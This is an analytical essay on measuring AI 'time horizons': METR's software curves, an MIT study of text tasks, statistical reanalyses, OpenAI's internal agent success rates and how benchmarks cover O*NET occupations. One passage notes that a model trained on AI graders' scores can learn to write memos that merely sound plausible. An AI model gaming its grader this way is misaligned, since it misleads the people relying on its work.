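The estimated horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The team's equation puts the 50% horizon of the best models in August 2025 at about 1,300 hours, nearly eight months of full-time work, and their 80% horizon at two or three minutes. For GPT-5 on software, the approximate curve in the table gives two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and about 27 minutes at 80%. AI would therefore look hundreds of times more capable on text work than on software at 50%, but about ten times less capable at 80%. The 1,300-hour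 figure also extrapolates far beyond the data, since in April only a tenth of the judges' times were longer than 30 hours.

Small changes in the ratings have similarly large effects on the estimated horizon. In April the team put the 50% horizon for the second quarter of 2024 at three hours. The July equation puts it at about 28 hours, though it raises the success rate on a three-hour task only from 50% to 57%. The passing grade matters just as much. When the team required an 8 (average work), the April horizon fell from three hours to nine minutes. With a 9, the models didn't reach 50% at any task length.

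Comparisons between studies also depend on the units, which are easy to mix up:

| Curve | Slope per doubling | Slope per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| METR, average of the curves for single models | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| MIT team's own fit to METR's data | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| MIT, best models only | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| MIT, all 41 models | 0.08 | 0.27 |

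The MIT team's fit to METR's data is flatter than METR's average, probably because the team fitted one curve to models from GPT-2 onward. Pooling weak and strong models flattens a curve, and a rough calculation from the spread of METR's horizons gives a slope close to 1.08. The gap between text work and software is therefore fourfold when both curves pool many models, and more than sixfold between the best text models and METR's single-model average.

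The MIT slopes are about a third of the minimum METR set when it compared fields. By that rule, text work doesn't have a time horizon, so the 2.7-month figure can't support the view that horizons grow at a similar rate in every field.

### What could make the curve too flat

The test may have removed much of what makes long tasks difficult. Someone who takes a week to design a training program spends much of it finding out the budget, asking managers what they need and discovering that the night shift can't attend. The assignment gives the budget, shifts and other constraints in a paragraph and limits the plan to 700 words, so writing it might be about as hard for a model as writing any other short document. Longer tasks presumably lose more of their difficulty this way than shorter ones do, which would raise success on them and flatten the curve of success against task length.

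The study's results on computing jobs also suggest that the same occupation can have a steep curve or a flat one, depending on the tasks tested. The April slope for Computer and Mathematical tasks was 0.25 per tenfold increase, about the same as for everything else. It should have been closer to METR's if the shape of the curve depended mainly on the occupation. But the study's computing tasks are very unlike METR's. In one, a network administrator has to plan a training session that moves 25 employees to a new login system. The winning answer was a detailed agenda, and nobody had to run the session or recover a locked account.

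The team acknowledges that self-contained assignments leave out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. As a safeguard, it asked each judge whether the assignment was realistic and representative of the O*NET task, and replaced the assignment if not. This deals with the concern that GPT-5 invented odd scenarios, but it does less about the length problem, because a judge can find a scenario realistic and still think of a week's work when asked how long it takes.

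The 60% is a success rate on tasks that GPT-4 had already picked out as suitable for AI, and the team limits its claims to these tasks. The team adds that its sample probably includes too many occupations whose workers are easy to survey, and that those that are harder to survey may also be harder to automate. As Mertens also told Murray, the success rates are not the share of tasks that firms could automate today, since in real jobs the necessary information may be incomplete or regulators may restrict its use.

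Another possible cause is error in the reported times. The judges estimated how long each assignment would take, usually after reading the AI's answers, and nobody timed the work. Random errors in task length make any curve look flatter, because some tasks labeled as long are really short and vice versa. The team simulated this with the METR slope of 1.08 and found that the median error would have to be 5.5-fold to bring the slope down to 0.27, which it considers implausible.

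That reply holds up fairly well against METR's experience. In a March research note, METR (2026) found that 80% of its staff's advance estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time, which corresponds to a median error of about twofold. Errors of that size in the MIT survey would reduce a slope of 1.08 to roughly 0.7. Prolific workers judging a paragraph-long scenario may do worse than METR's researchers, but for error to be the full explanation, a fifth of their time estimates would have to be off by a factor of more than 25. The few people who gave their estimates before seeing the answers came from a small pilot, and excluding them hardly changed the result.

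Random grading errors would also flatten the curve, because each answer is graded only as a pass or a fail. The team underestimates this problem when it says that noise in the ratings is unlikely to bias its estimates much. If judges wrongly passed a fifth of the bad answers and wrongly failed a fifth of the good ones, the slope near the middle of the curve would fall by 40%. Each answer had only one judge, so there are no second ratings to show how common such mistakes were. Combined with a twofold error in the times, mistakes at that rate would reduce a slope of 1.08 to a little over 0.4. That is still about 50% steeper than 0.27, so at least part of the flatness is probably real for this kind of test.

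The team ruled out several simpler explanations. METR's data include tasks of a few seconds that nearly every model gets right, but dropping the shortest ones lowered the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Curves for individual models were not systematically steeper than the pooled one. In the survey, the slope fell from 0.36 in the first wave, when judges saw the models' answers in a fixed order, to 0.24 after the team randomized the order. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation lowered it further, to 0.17.

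A more practical weakness is that the survey included no models newer than August 2025, and the best software horizon has since grown from about two hours to about a work week. If the rising-tide trend holds, models released in November 2026 should succeed on about 81% of 90-minute text tasks, up from 71%. If someone repeated the survey with GPT-6 Astra and found a 95% success rate, text work would look much more like software than it did in 2025.

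### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's method depends on long tasks being harder for AI than short ones, and the MIT team proposes a reason why this would be truer of software. Suppose a task consists partly of steps that depend on each other, so that one serious mistake ruins the result. The number of such steps grows with the task's length T:

number of dependent steps = N × T^γ

N is a constant, and γ (gamma) measures how much more interdependent a task becomes as it gets longer. METR's logistic curve follows if the number of steps a model can complete before its first serious mistake has a particular bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. The curve's slope is then γ divided by the spread of that distribution.

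If software had a γ of 1, a task ten times as long would have ten times as many dependent steps. With the same spread, a slope a quarter as steep as software's means a γ of 0.25, so a task ten times as long would have only about 1.8 times as many. This seems plausible for many documents. Each section of a staff handbook takes time to write, but a weak section on parking doesn't spoil the one on sick leave, whereas a program with one broken function may not run at all. METR's finding that video length barely affects success on questions about videos would fit the same explanation.

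The theory hasn't had an independent test, because the MIT team has no count of dependent steps. Researchers could get one by asking workers which parts of a task rely on earlier parts, then test whether tasks with longer chains have lower success at the same total length. Until then, a flat slope could come from loosely connected work, from assignments that leave out the connections, or from noisy ratings.

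Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian examined the same assumption in METR's own data in October 2026. In METR's curve, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and fitted its shape to the data, requiring only that it never fall. All 26 AIs shared the same spline. A fuller version of the model, taken from the theory of exam design, also estimates a separate difficulty for each of the 228 tasks, based on which AIs solved it. Human time predicts that difficulty, but tasks of equal length can still differ.

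The two statisticians then hid a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the hidden ones. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, a range that includes the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models the three methods give nearly the same results, so this doesn't change the recent software trend much.

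Human time predicts difficulty well on METR's tasks, except between two and 30 minutes, where the curve is flat. An AI whose horizon rose from four minutes to 15 was barely more likely to succeed at any length, so the jump on METR's chart exaggerated its progress. The same exaggeration occurs all along the MIT curve, where a task's length barely helps predict whether a particular answer will pass and by itself accounts for about half a percent of the statistical fit.

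Nguyen and Fithian separate two properties that a single horizon figure combines. Predictiveness is how well human time predicts AI success. Comparability is whether the same proportional increase means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. METR's software tasks have good predictiveness overall but poor comparability around the 2–30 minute range. Nguyen and Fithian cite the MIT study as a case of low predictiveness, but add that AI could still have a single underlying level of ability on such work even if human time is the wrong way to measure it. Their analysis assumes that the test tasks are representative of real work, and the more serious doubt about the MIT assignments is whether they are.

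They also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be tracking a general ability at software tasks, with minutes and hours as convenient labels. For an occupation where those labels don't fit, the ability scale could still show the rate of progress, but in units less intuitive than "a day's work".

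Variation among tasks of equal length also makes horizons at high success rates less reliable. METR's method doesn't model this variation, and *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long as a result. The problem should be worse on text work, where length explains almost none of the variation.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's time-horizon method to an online collection of math problems that people solve by programming. The method ranked the models sensibly, and a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, gave a similar ranking and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on whose solving times it used and which problems each model attempted.

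Software may not keep its steep curve either. METR's older tasks took at most 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising linearly beyond that. A month-long software project might be a collection of loosely connected pieces, like the staff handbook, or all of it might depend on one early design decision.

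## The case that gains carry over mainly to checkable work

AI's success on software tasks has risen several times faster than its success on the text work that the MIT team tested. One explanation is that developers improve models by having them practice tasks that a program can score, and software has far more of these than most other work does.

On this view, AI gains carry over mainly to the checkable tasks within each occupation. AI should soon get very good at checking a paralegal's citations, since a program can look up whether a court decision exists and still stands, but it could remain poor at telling a client whether to settle. In software, it should improve faster at fixing bugs than at deciding which program is worth building. METR's chart would then be a fair guide to how fast AI is improving at citation checks, but a poor guide to its progress on legal advice.

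### How training favors checkable tasks

Language models first learn from enormous amounts of existing text, which covers law and nursing as well as code. Developers then train them by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. Developers repeat this with many tasks.

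Suppose an AI developer wants to grade a thousand attempts at one assignment. If the assignment is to fix a bug, running the tests might take a minute per attempt, and computers can run them all at once. If it is to write a legal memo that takes a lawyer half an hour to grade, grading them all takes 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work. Training would need thousands of such assignments.

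Human grades are also less consistent than test results. If graders pass a fifth of the bad memos and fail a fifth of the good ones, the gap in pass rates between good and bad memos is 60% as large as with perfect grading. Training then needs nearly three times as many attempts to detect the same difference in quality.

Some work gets no feedback until long afterward. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Finding out whether the choice was good may take a year of work, and even then nobody learns how the rejected directions would have turned out. A model could practice fixing bugs millions of times in that year.

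Developers can get around this by training a model on people's ratings of its answers, or by having one model grade another's work against written criteria, which makes grading a memo almost as easy as running a test. But the training is then only as good as the grader. If AI models can't yet tell a good memo from a merely plausible one, a model trained on their grades learns to write memos that sound plausible, whether or not they are good.

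The pattern of recent progress fits this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, fields that developers have targeted and where software can verify answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks with harder-to-verify answers. It saw no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models tackle without external tools, though it had too little early data to be sure. A program can score WeirdML too, so being easy to check may not be enough for progress to speed up. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't speed up there because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setup.

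None of this evidence comes from an experiment. An experiment would take two copies of a model, give one extra reinforcement learning on code and math only, and have experts grade legal memos from both without knowing which copy wrote them. If the extra training improved the memos, it would mean habits such as planning and catching one's own mistakes carry over. Comparisons of released models can't show this, because the companies that train on code also buy training data for law, finance and other industries.

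*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* examines why agents are so much better at some tasks than others. It starts partly from a claim by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify. The paper tests several hypotheses on METR's records of agents at work and finds little or no support for any of them, probably because of limits in the method and the data. An effect of checkability would be hard to see in METR's tasks anyway, because a program scores all of the older ones.

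Some easily checked tasks are still very hard for AI. Anyone can see whether a cup of coffee has been made, but METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's real-world time horizon for making one at about two minutes. A program can usually check whether a computer-use task succeeded, but METR found much shorter time horizons there than in software. Developers can train AI on checkable tasks, but it can still lack the perception or physical control to do them.

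### METR's judgment tasks

The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that much of what people do at work is less well defined and harder to verify than METR's tasks. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks whose results someone has to judge, choosing ones that matter for automating AI research.

In one task, models designed new tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

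The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass METR's bar without its staff finding it useful.

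The philosophy result matters for training models on judgment work. If models score arguments less well than people do, a developer who uses them to grade essays is training on worse feedback than people would give. A model that scored arguments as well as people do would make grading much cheaper and weaken the case for expecting slow progress on judgment work. Philosophy may be an unusually hard case, though. An AI might well be able to judge whether a lease contains the clauses a landlord asked for before it can judge a philosophical argument.

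The evaluation-design result is evidence against the strictest version of the view, that AI improves only at tasks it can practice with a scoring program. Opus 5.5 is better at designing evaluations than models were a year ago, even though no program can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. General reasoning skills learned from code and math may have helped, or METR's kind of work may resemble tasks that developers train on directly. The milder version, that judgment improves more slowly than checkable skills, is hard to test this way because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year can't be converted into a doubling time. Staff may also expect more of an evaluation as models get better at the old ones.

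Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because those are the tasks that would settle it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move to more open-ended evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did less well on them.

METR had found the same problem earlier in ordinary programming. In 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR's reviewers judged the work as a whole, none of the changes they looked at was ready for the project to accept. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. The automatic tests checked whether the code worked, but the people who maintain a project also have to read and extend it. Today's models are far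 better, so the exact figures are out of date, but the gap shows how a horizon based on automatic tests can overstate how much usable work an agent does, even in software.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI

OpenAI now publishes figures on how often agents finish the work its researchers give them. Most of this work involves software, but the researchers need it done, and nobody designed it for a benchmark.

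OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in the agents' sessions would have taken a person and to decide whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI counts only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. The excluded tasks are probably less checkable, so the success rates describe the easier-to-check part of the researchers' work.

Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths, but a person stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

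In November, OpenAI published a second report with success rates for work that agents finish without anyone stepping in. The first two rows of the table below come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other rows are rough calculations based on those figures, using the middle of each range as the task length (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and the kind of curve METR uses, drawn through the two points.

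| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Inside OpenAI, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. Over roughly the same period, the longest horizon on METR's software tasks grew 3.3-fold, from about 12 hours to about a work week. The horizon inside OpenAI grew slightly more slowly than the one on METR's tests and was far shorter, at about an eighteenth of a 40-hour week.

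The 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, hardly moved. Agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far below the task lengths that OpenAI's two ranges cover.

OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed over the period. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would raise success rates even if the agents had stayed the same. But they also began to hand over longer and higher-level work, which may have lowered those rates. The figures don't separate these effects from the effect of better models.

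Success also varied a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of ... research tasks*, reports a 79% success rate on checks of training runs and a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding (writing the software that runs a trained model for its users). At METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a 16-fold difference in length would produce a gap that large.

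This doesn't fit the feedback argument very well, because agents usually fail at inference code even though a program can test whether it is fast and gives the right output. These tasks may be longer or harder than checking on a training run. The code may also depend on details of OpenAI's systems that a model hasn't seen, in which case agents would be missing knowledge of the company rather than feedback on their work.

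The researchers' comments fit the argument better. Those OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". The September report sorted the agents' output by research activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, using a list that Epoch AI had modeled on O*NET. Output in every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

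AI may be starting to contribute research ideas. The interviewees said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents that fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. Such heavy use makes sense if the researchers can quickly tell when an agent has failed. If a researcher hands over a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success and needs 15 minutes to check the result, the expected saving is 0.46 × 3 hours minus 15 minutes, or about 68 minutes. If checking took an hour and a half, as it might for a legal opinion, the researcher would lose about seven minutes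 on average. Checkable work therefore has a second advantage, because agents are worth using on it at lower success rates.

Even in math, checking can lag behind the release of results. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of results from an internal model on October 6, many of them with formal versions. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

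### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasts built on METR's trend greatly overstate how long a task AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He uses the new company data to compare the 80% horizons that the benchmarks imply with those inside OpenAI and Google, which has published similar data about its model Gemini 4 Argon.

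Naam calculates the benchmark horizon by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon. When the comparison uses each company's own models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

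Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with that of the best model from any company on September 1. That model's benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 16 minutes in the table above, which comes only from OpenAI's two published success rates, is close to Naam's figure for OpenAI.

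Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The table also fits this, but the 50% horizon did not stall in the same way. The claim that AI is improving much more slowly in real work than on benchmarks therefore applies mostly to reliable work. Slower growth in reliability matters a lot to a firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but much less to a researcher who checks everything.

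Naam's critics have objected to the conversion from Epoch's index. The conversion is indirect, and Epoch's researchers derived it from models much weaker than today's. But an error in the index would have to be very large to explain the result. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 index points by Epoch's rule of thumb, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

METR's 80% horizons may be a less reliable part of the comparison. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated that they are about ten times too long. If so, and if Naam's conversion carries that error over, correcting it would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Errors in human times are a smaller concern, since the largest error ErnestScribbler considered would shift horizons only 2.3-fold.

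The internal figures may have a similar problem, because they fall between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found the difficulty curve to be nearly flat. If the curve is also nearly flat for real research tasks, an agent that is reliable on 12-minute tasks is probably almost as reliable on 30-minute ones, and a small change in its success rate could move its 80% horizon anywhere in that range.

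Another objection is that researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks. An agent might need access it doesn't have, or the idea it has to test might not work. Benchmark designers usually remove such tasks. The table shows how much including them would shorten measured horizons, assuming METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling on the tasks that can be done.

| Share of impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest to reach 80% overall | 80% horizon becomes shorter by | 50% horizon becomes shorter by |
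|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 15% | 94% | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 100% | no horizon exists | 1.8 times |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap, and as long as some remain, the 80% horizon will grow slowly however good the models get. Real jobs also contain impossible tasks, and employees are expected to notice them and say so. An agent that did the same would be doing the job correctly, so a classifier that counts this as a failure is too harsh. It therefore matters a great deal how OpenAI's classifier treats such cases.

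Some critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could narrow the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which compare the best model anywhere with the two companies' internal results, but it doesn't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold ones. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam criticizes it for this. It does report that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. Claude also supplies some of the ratings behind the figure, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

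In an assessment of Anthropic published on November 5, METR found that the company's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This is good evidence that AI is speeding up progress on well-defined work, but The Rundown AI notes that the gains might not carry over to research with less clear goals.

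The objection that researchers hand over harder tasks as models improve helps to explain slow growth, but it explains less of the gap itself. OpenAI reports success separately for each task length, so tasks would have to get harder without getting longer. This is quite possible, since a three-hour task might have been a routine fix in March and an experiment that could fail in several ways by October. But researchers also get better at choosing tasks that suit the agents, which has the opposite effect.

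A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that METR and OpenAI may be counting different people's hours. METR's hours are those of outsiders new to the code. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would take, and if it assumes that person is one of the company's own researchers, each hour covers much more work. If the five- to 18-fold difference that METR found between contractors and maintainers applies here, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours and 13 minutes would take an outsider 11 to 40 hours, the top of which matches the work week that METR measures.

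So the 18-fold gap at 50% success isn't good evidence that METR mismeasured its tasks, or that agents are much worse at real software work than at tests. But the gap matters to anyone using the chart to predict what an agent can do for an employer, because the employer's alternative is usually somebody who knows the project. Even within software, benchmark horizons need a large correction before they apply to company work. Their growth rate carries over fairly well at 50% success and badly at 80%. Researchers at an AI company do work that is closer to METR's tasks than almost anyone's. If they see a gap this wide, a law firm should expect at least as wide a gap on its own files, where grading is slower and the developers have had less to train on.

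## How much of human work the tests cover

Tests made of legal work would best show a law firm how far METR's chart applies to its own files, but there are hardly any. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford mapped the 72,342 tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks to O*NET. Only about 0.3% of the tasks were legal work.

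METR's own tasks aren't among the 43, but they would presumably add little to the count because most of them belong to one job family, Computer and Mathematical.

### From a test task to a place in O*NET

The team organized O*NET into two trees. The first sorts work by who does it, starting with 23 job families, which split into 743 occupations and then 5,806 task statements that involve using a computer. For example, "Prepare adjusting journal entries" falls under accountants, who fall under Business and Financial Operations. The second tree sorts work by what a person is doing, whatever the job. Its four main branches are taking in information, thinking, producing output and interacting with others, and they end in O*NET's 41 broad work activities, such as "Getting Information".

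GPT-5 then read each task's instructions alongside a text version of the trees and named every fitting path from the trunk out along the branches. The team discusses the task "build a music recommendation system". On the activity tree, it presumably belongs under output, at "Working with Computers". On the job tree, it could go under Computer and Mathematical, because the system has to be programmed, or under the media family, because the task is about music. The instructions don't specify which, and the people who checked the labels sometimes chose differently from the model.

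Once the tasks have their paths, the team calculates

coverage = different paths that the tasks touch ÷ all the paths in the tree

The published figures for the job tree are all multiples of 1/23, which means that coverage is the share of the 23 job families with at least one task. If GPT-5 assigns the music system task only to the Computer and Mathematical family, coverage rises from zero to 4.3%, and a thousand more programming tasks in that family would not raise it further. If GPT-5 also assigns the task to the media family, this one task covers 8.7% of the job tree.

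The researchers mapped a sample of 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Three benchmarks contain two-thirds of all the tasks, and many tasks are much alike, such as the 12,251 shopping tasks in a benchmark called WebShop. The researchers drew tasks in batches of five until new batches hardly raised coverage. They then reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times to check whether the order mattered, and the stopping point barely changed. For WebShop, about 14 tasks were enough.

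### Where the tests cluster

Together, the 43 benchmarks include tasks from 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 work activities (85.4%). Coverage of activities is higher because the same activities recur in most jobs, and one task can involve several.

The table compares a few of the benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of assignments that experts wrote for 44 occupations, and GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants.

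| Benchmark | Tasks mapped | Job families touched (of 23) | Work activities touched (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | 198 | 2 | 5 |
| SWE-bench | 300 | 3 | 7 |
| OSWorld | 390 | 7 | 19 |
| GAIA | 300 | 11 | 11 |
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| All 43 | 10,288 | 13 | 35 |

GDPval has fewer tasks than SWE-bench but touches more than three times as many job families and activities. It touches eleven families, nearly half the total, and the other 42 benchmarks together add only two more. But GDPval's 44 occupations are about 6% of the 743 in the job tree.

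Coverage is much more lopsided when measured by tasks instead of categories. The benchmarks overwhelmingly test Computer and Mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management gets 1.4% of the examples, though 88% of its work is digital. Architecture and Engineering gets 0.7% (71% digital) and Legal 0.3% (70% digital). These percentages are shares of 19,179 examples, nearly twice the number of tasks sampled, probably because a task counts once for each job family it involves. By this count, the 43 benchmarks contain about 60 legal examples in total.

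The tests also cover work activities unevenly. "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" take up a disproportionate share of the tasks, but they represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the team weights each activity by its importance in each job. Almost no tasks involve interacting with other people, even though nearly every job does. One of the few exceptions is Sotopia, a benchmark in which models act out social situations.

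Wang and colleagues say coverage is uneven because researchers prefer fields where they can easily state a task clearly and check the result. Reinforcement learning favors the same fields, so thin coverage of legal work may be a reason to expect slower progress there as well as a gap in the evidence. However, public benchmarks don't show everything developers train on.

Even in the fields the benchmarks cover, most tasks are too simple to produce a curve like METR's. The team measured complexity by the number of steps in the agent's workflow, because it thinks human completion time reflects the person's ability as well as the task's difficulty. For example, filling in and checking a PDF form with calculated tax credits is at level 12. On software tasks, success fell sharply as complexity rose. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks were at level six or below. So for most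 occupations, the public tests couldn't show how steeply success falls on long tasks even if someone timed people on them.

### Coverage is not representativeness

Coverage is the share of job categories that the test tasks touch. Representativeness is whether the tasks have the scope, context and difficulty of the real work. A benchmark with one easy question for each of the 23 job families would have 100% coverage but be nearly useless to a law firm. Five hundred real paralegal assignments, with their files and deadlines, would cover only one family but be the best evidence anyone has about paralegal work.

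The 43 benchmarks are less representative of human work than their coverage suggests. Of their tasks, 27.0% involve a single work activity, and only 8.5% draw on more than three job families. The team's project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, notes that some tasks look like real work but need little knowledge of the field. GAIA ties with GDPval on job families, but its tasks are questions to answer, while GDPval's require finished documents and spreadsheets.

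A set of tests can cover every skill on a list but test each one only lightly. The 263 test tasks in *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) cover all 35 skills listed by O*NET, with seven or eight tasks for each. To test negotiation, the researchers give the model a written scenario with several parties. This may well measure whether a model understands negotiation, but the model doesn't have to deal with people who can get angry or walk out.

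*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how much of each occupation its test items cover. Models scored 0.88 on 114 items that the researchers matched to economists, but those items relate to only two of the ten intermediate-level activities that O*NET lists for the job. For purchasing coordinators, models scored 0.83 on 117 items, which relate to one activity of ten.

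An unrepresentative test can still measure the rate of progress. If the gap between the test and real work is constant, it doesn't change the doubling time, just as a constant error in METR's figures for how long tasks take people doesn't. A legal benchmark that omits work with clients gets the rate wrong only if AI's skill with clients improves at a different speed from its other legal skills, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether it does.

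### How far to trust the mapping

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked GPT-5's labels. In the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with 92% and 93% of the labels. Either way, about one label in ten is doubtful. The students judged labels the model had already assigned instead of choosing their own, which probably raised agreement.

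Errors at that rate don't change the finding that legal work is rare. A tenth of the 19,179 examples is about 1,900, and a sixth of those would have to be legal tasks that GPT-5 put in other categories for Legal to reach even 2% of the total. The coverage figures are more sensitive to errors. One match is enough to count a family as covered, so a single wrong label could add 4.3 percentage points.

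The results also depend on how generously the labeler assigns categories. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 work activities for an Australian bank. These benchmarks covered only 24 activities, against 35 in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study by Wang and colleagues, which used less than a tenth as many benchmarks. The other 17 activities, which are physical and managerial, had no benchmark. Hudson classified each benchmark as a whole by what it mainly measures. Wang and colleagues labeled individual tasks, asked for every activity that applied, and included some social and physical benchmarks. Their 85.4% is best read as the share of activities that appear anywhere in the tests, and Hudson's 59% as the share that are the main focus of at least one benchmark.

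Other studies that use models to sort O*NET's tasks have the same problem. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used GPT-4o to pick out tasks that people do on computers. It found 10,131 such tasks in 512 occupations, while Wang's team had 5,806 tasks in 743. The researchers reviewed the results and found that GPT-4o had excluded some nursing and teaching occupations. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) counts tasks that are hard to hand over to AI because they involve, for example, legal liability or dealing with people. A keyword search found 632 such tasks, and a pilot method that compared meanings found 1,142.

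The coverage figures mean least for physical work. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities for simulated robots, includes 50 tasks from nine job families, three times as many families as SWE-bench. But Wang's team warns that instructions in such benchmarks are often as simple as "pick up trash", and asks readers to treat its findings on physical work with caution. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) is, as far as its researchers know, the first robotics simulation benchmark to draw on occupation data.

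O*NET is also incomplete. GPT-5 could not place 8.0% of the tasks in the job tree, either because they aren't really work or because O*NET doesn't list that kind of work. A new job such as supervising a team of AI agents may take years to appear there. O*NET's current version has 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that the wording of a task can make it seem suitable for AI when doing it requires being in the room, responding in real time or taking responsibility for the outcome.

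### Going through abilities instead

Ten job families have no test among the 43 benchmarks. An older approach avoids this problem by looking at the abilities that tests and jobs have in common. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and Tolan, Pesole and colleagues used it to rank occupations in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021). They linked 59 generic work tasks, such as reading letters or lifting people, to 14 cognitive abilities, and linked the abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. This let them use benchmarks that don't resemble any job. For example, playing Go well requires planning and memory, as do many occupations.

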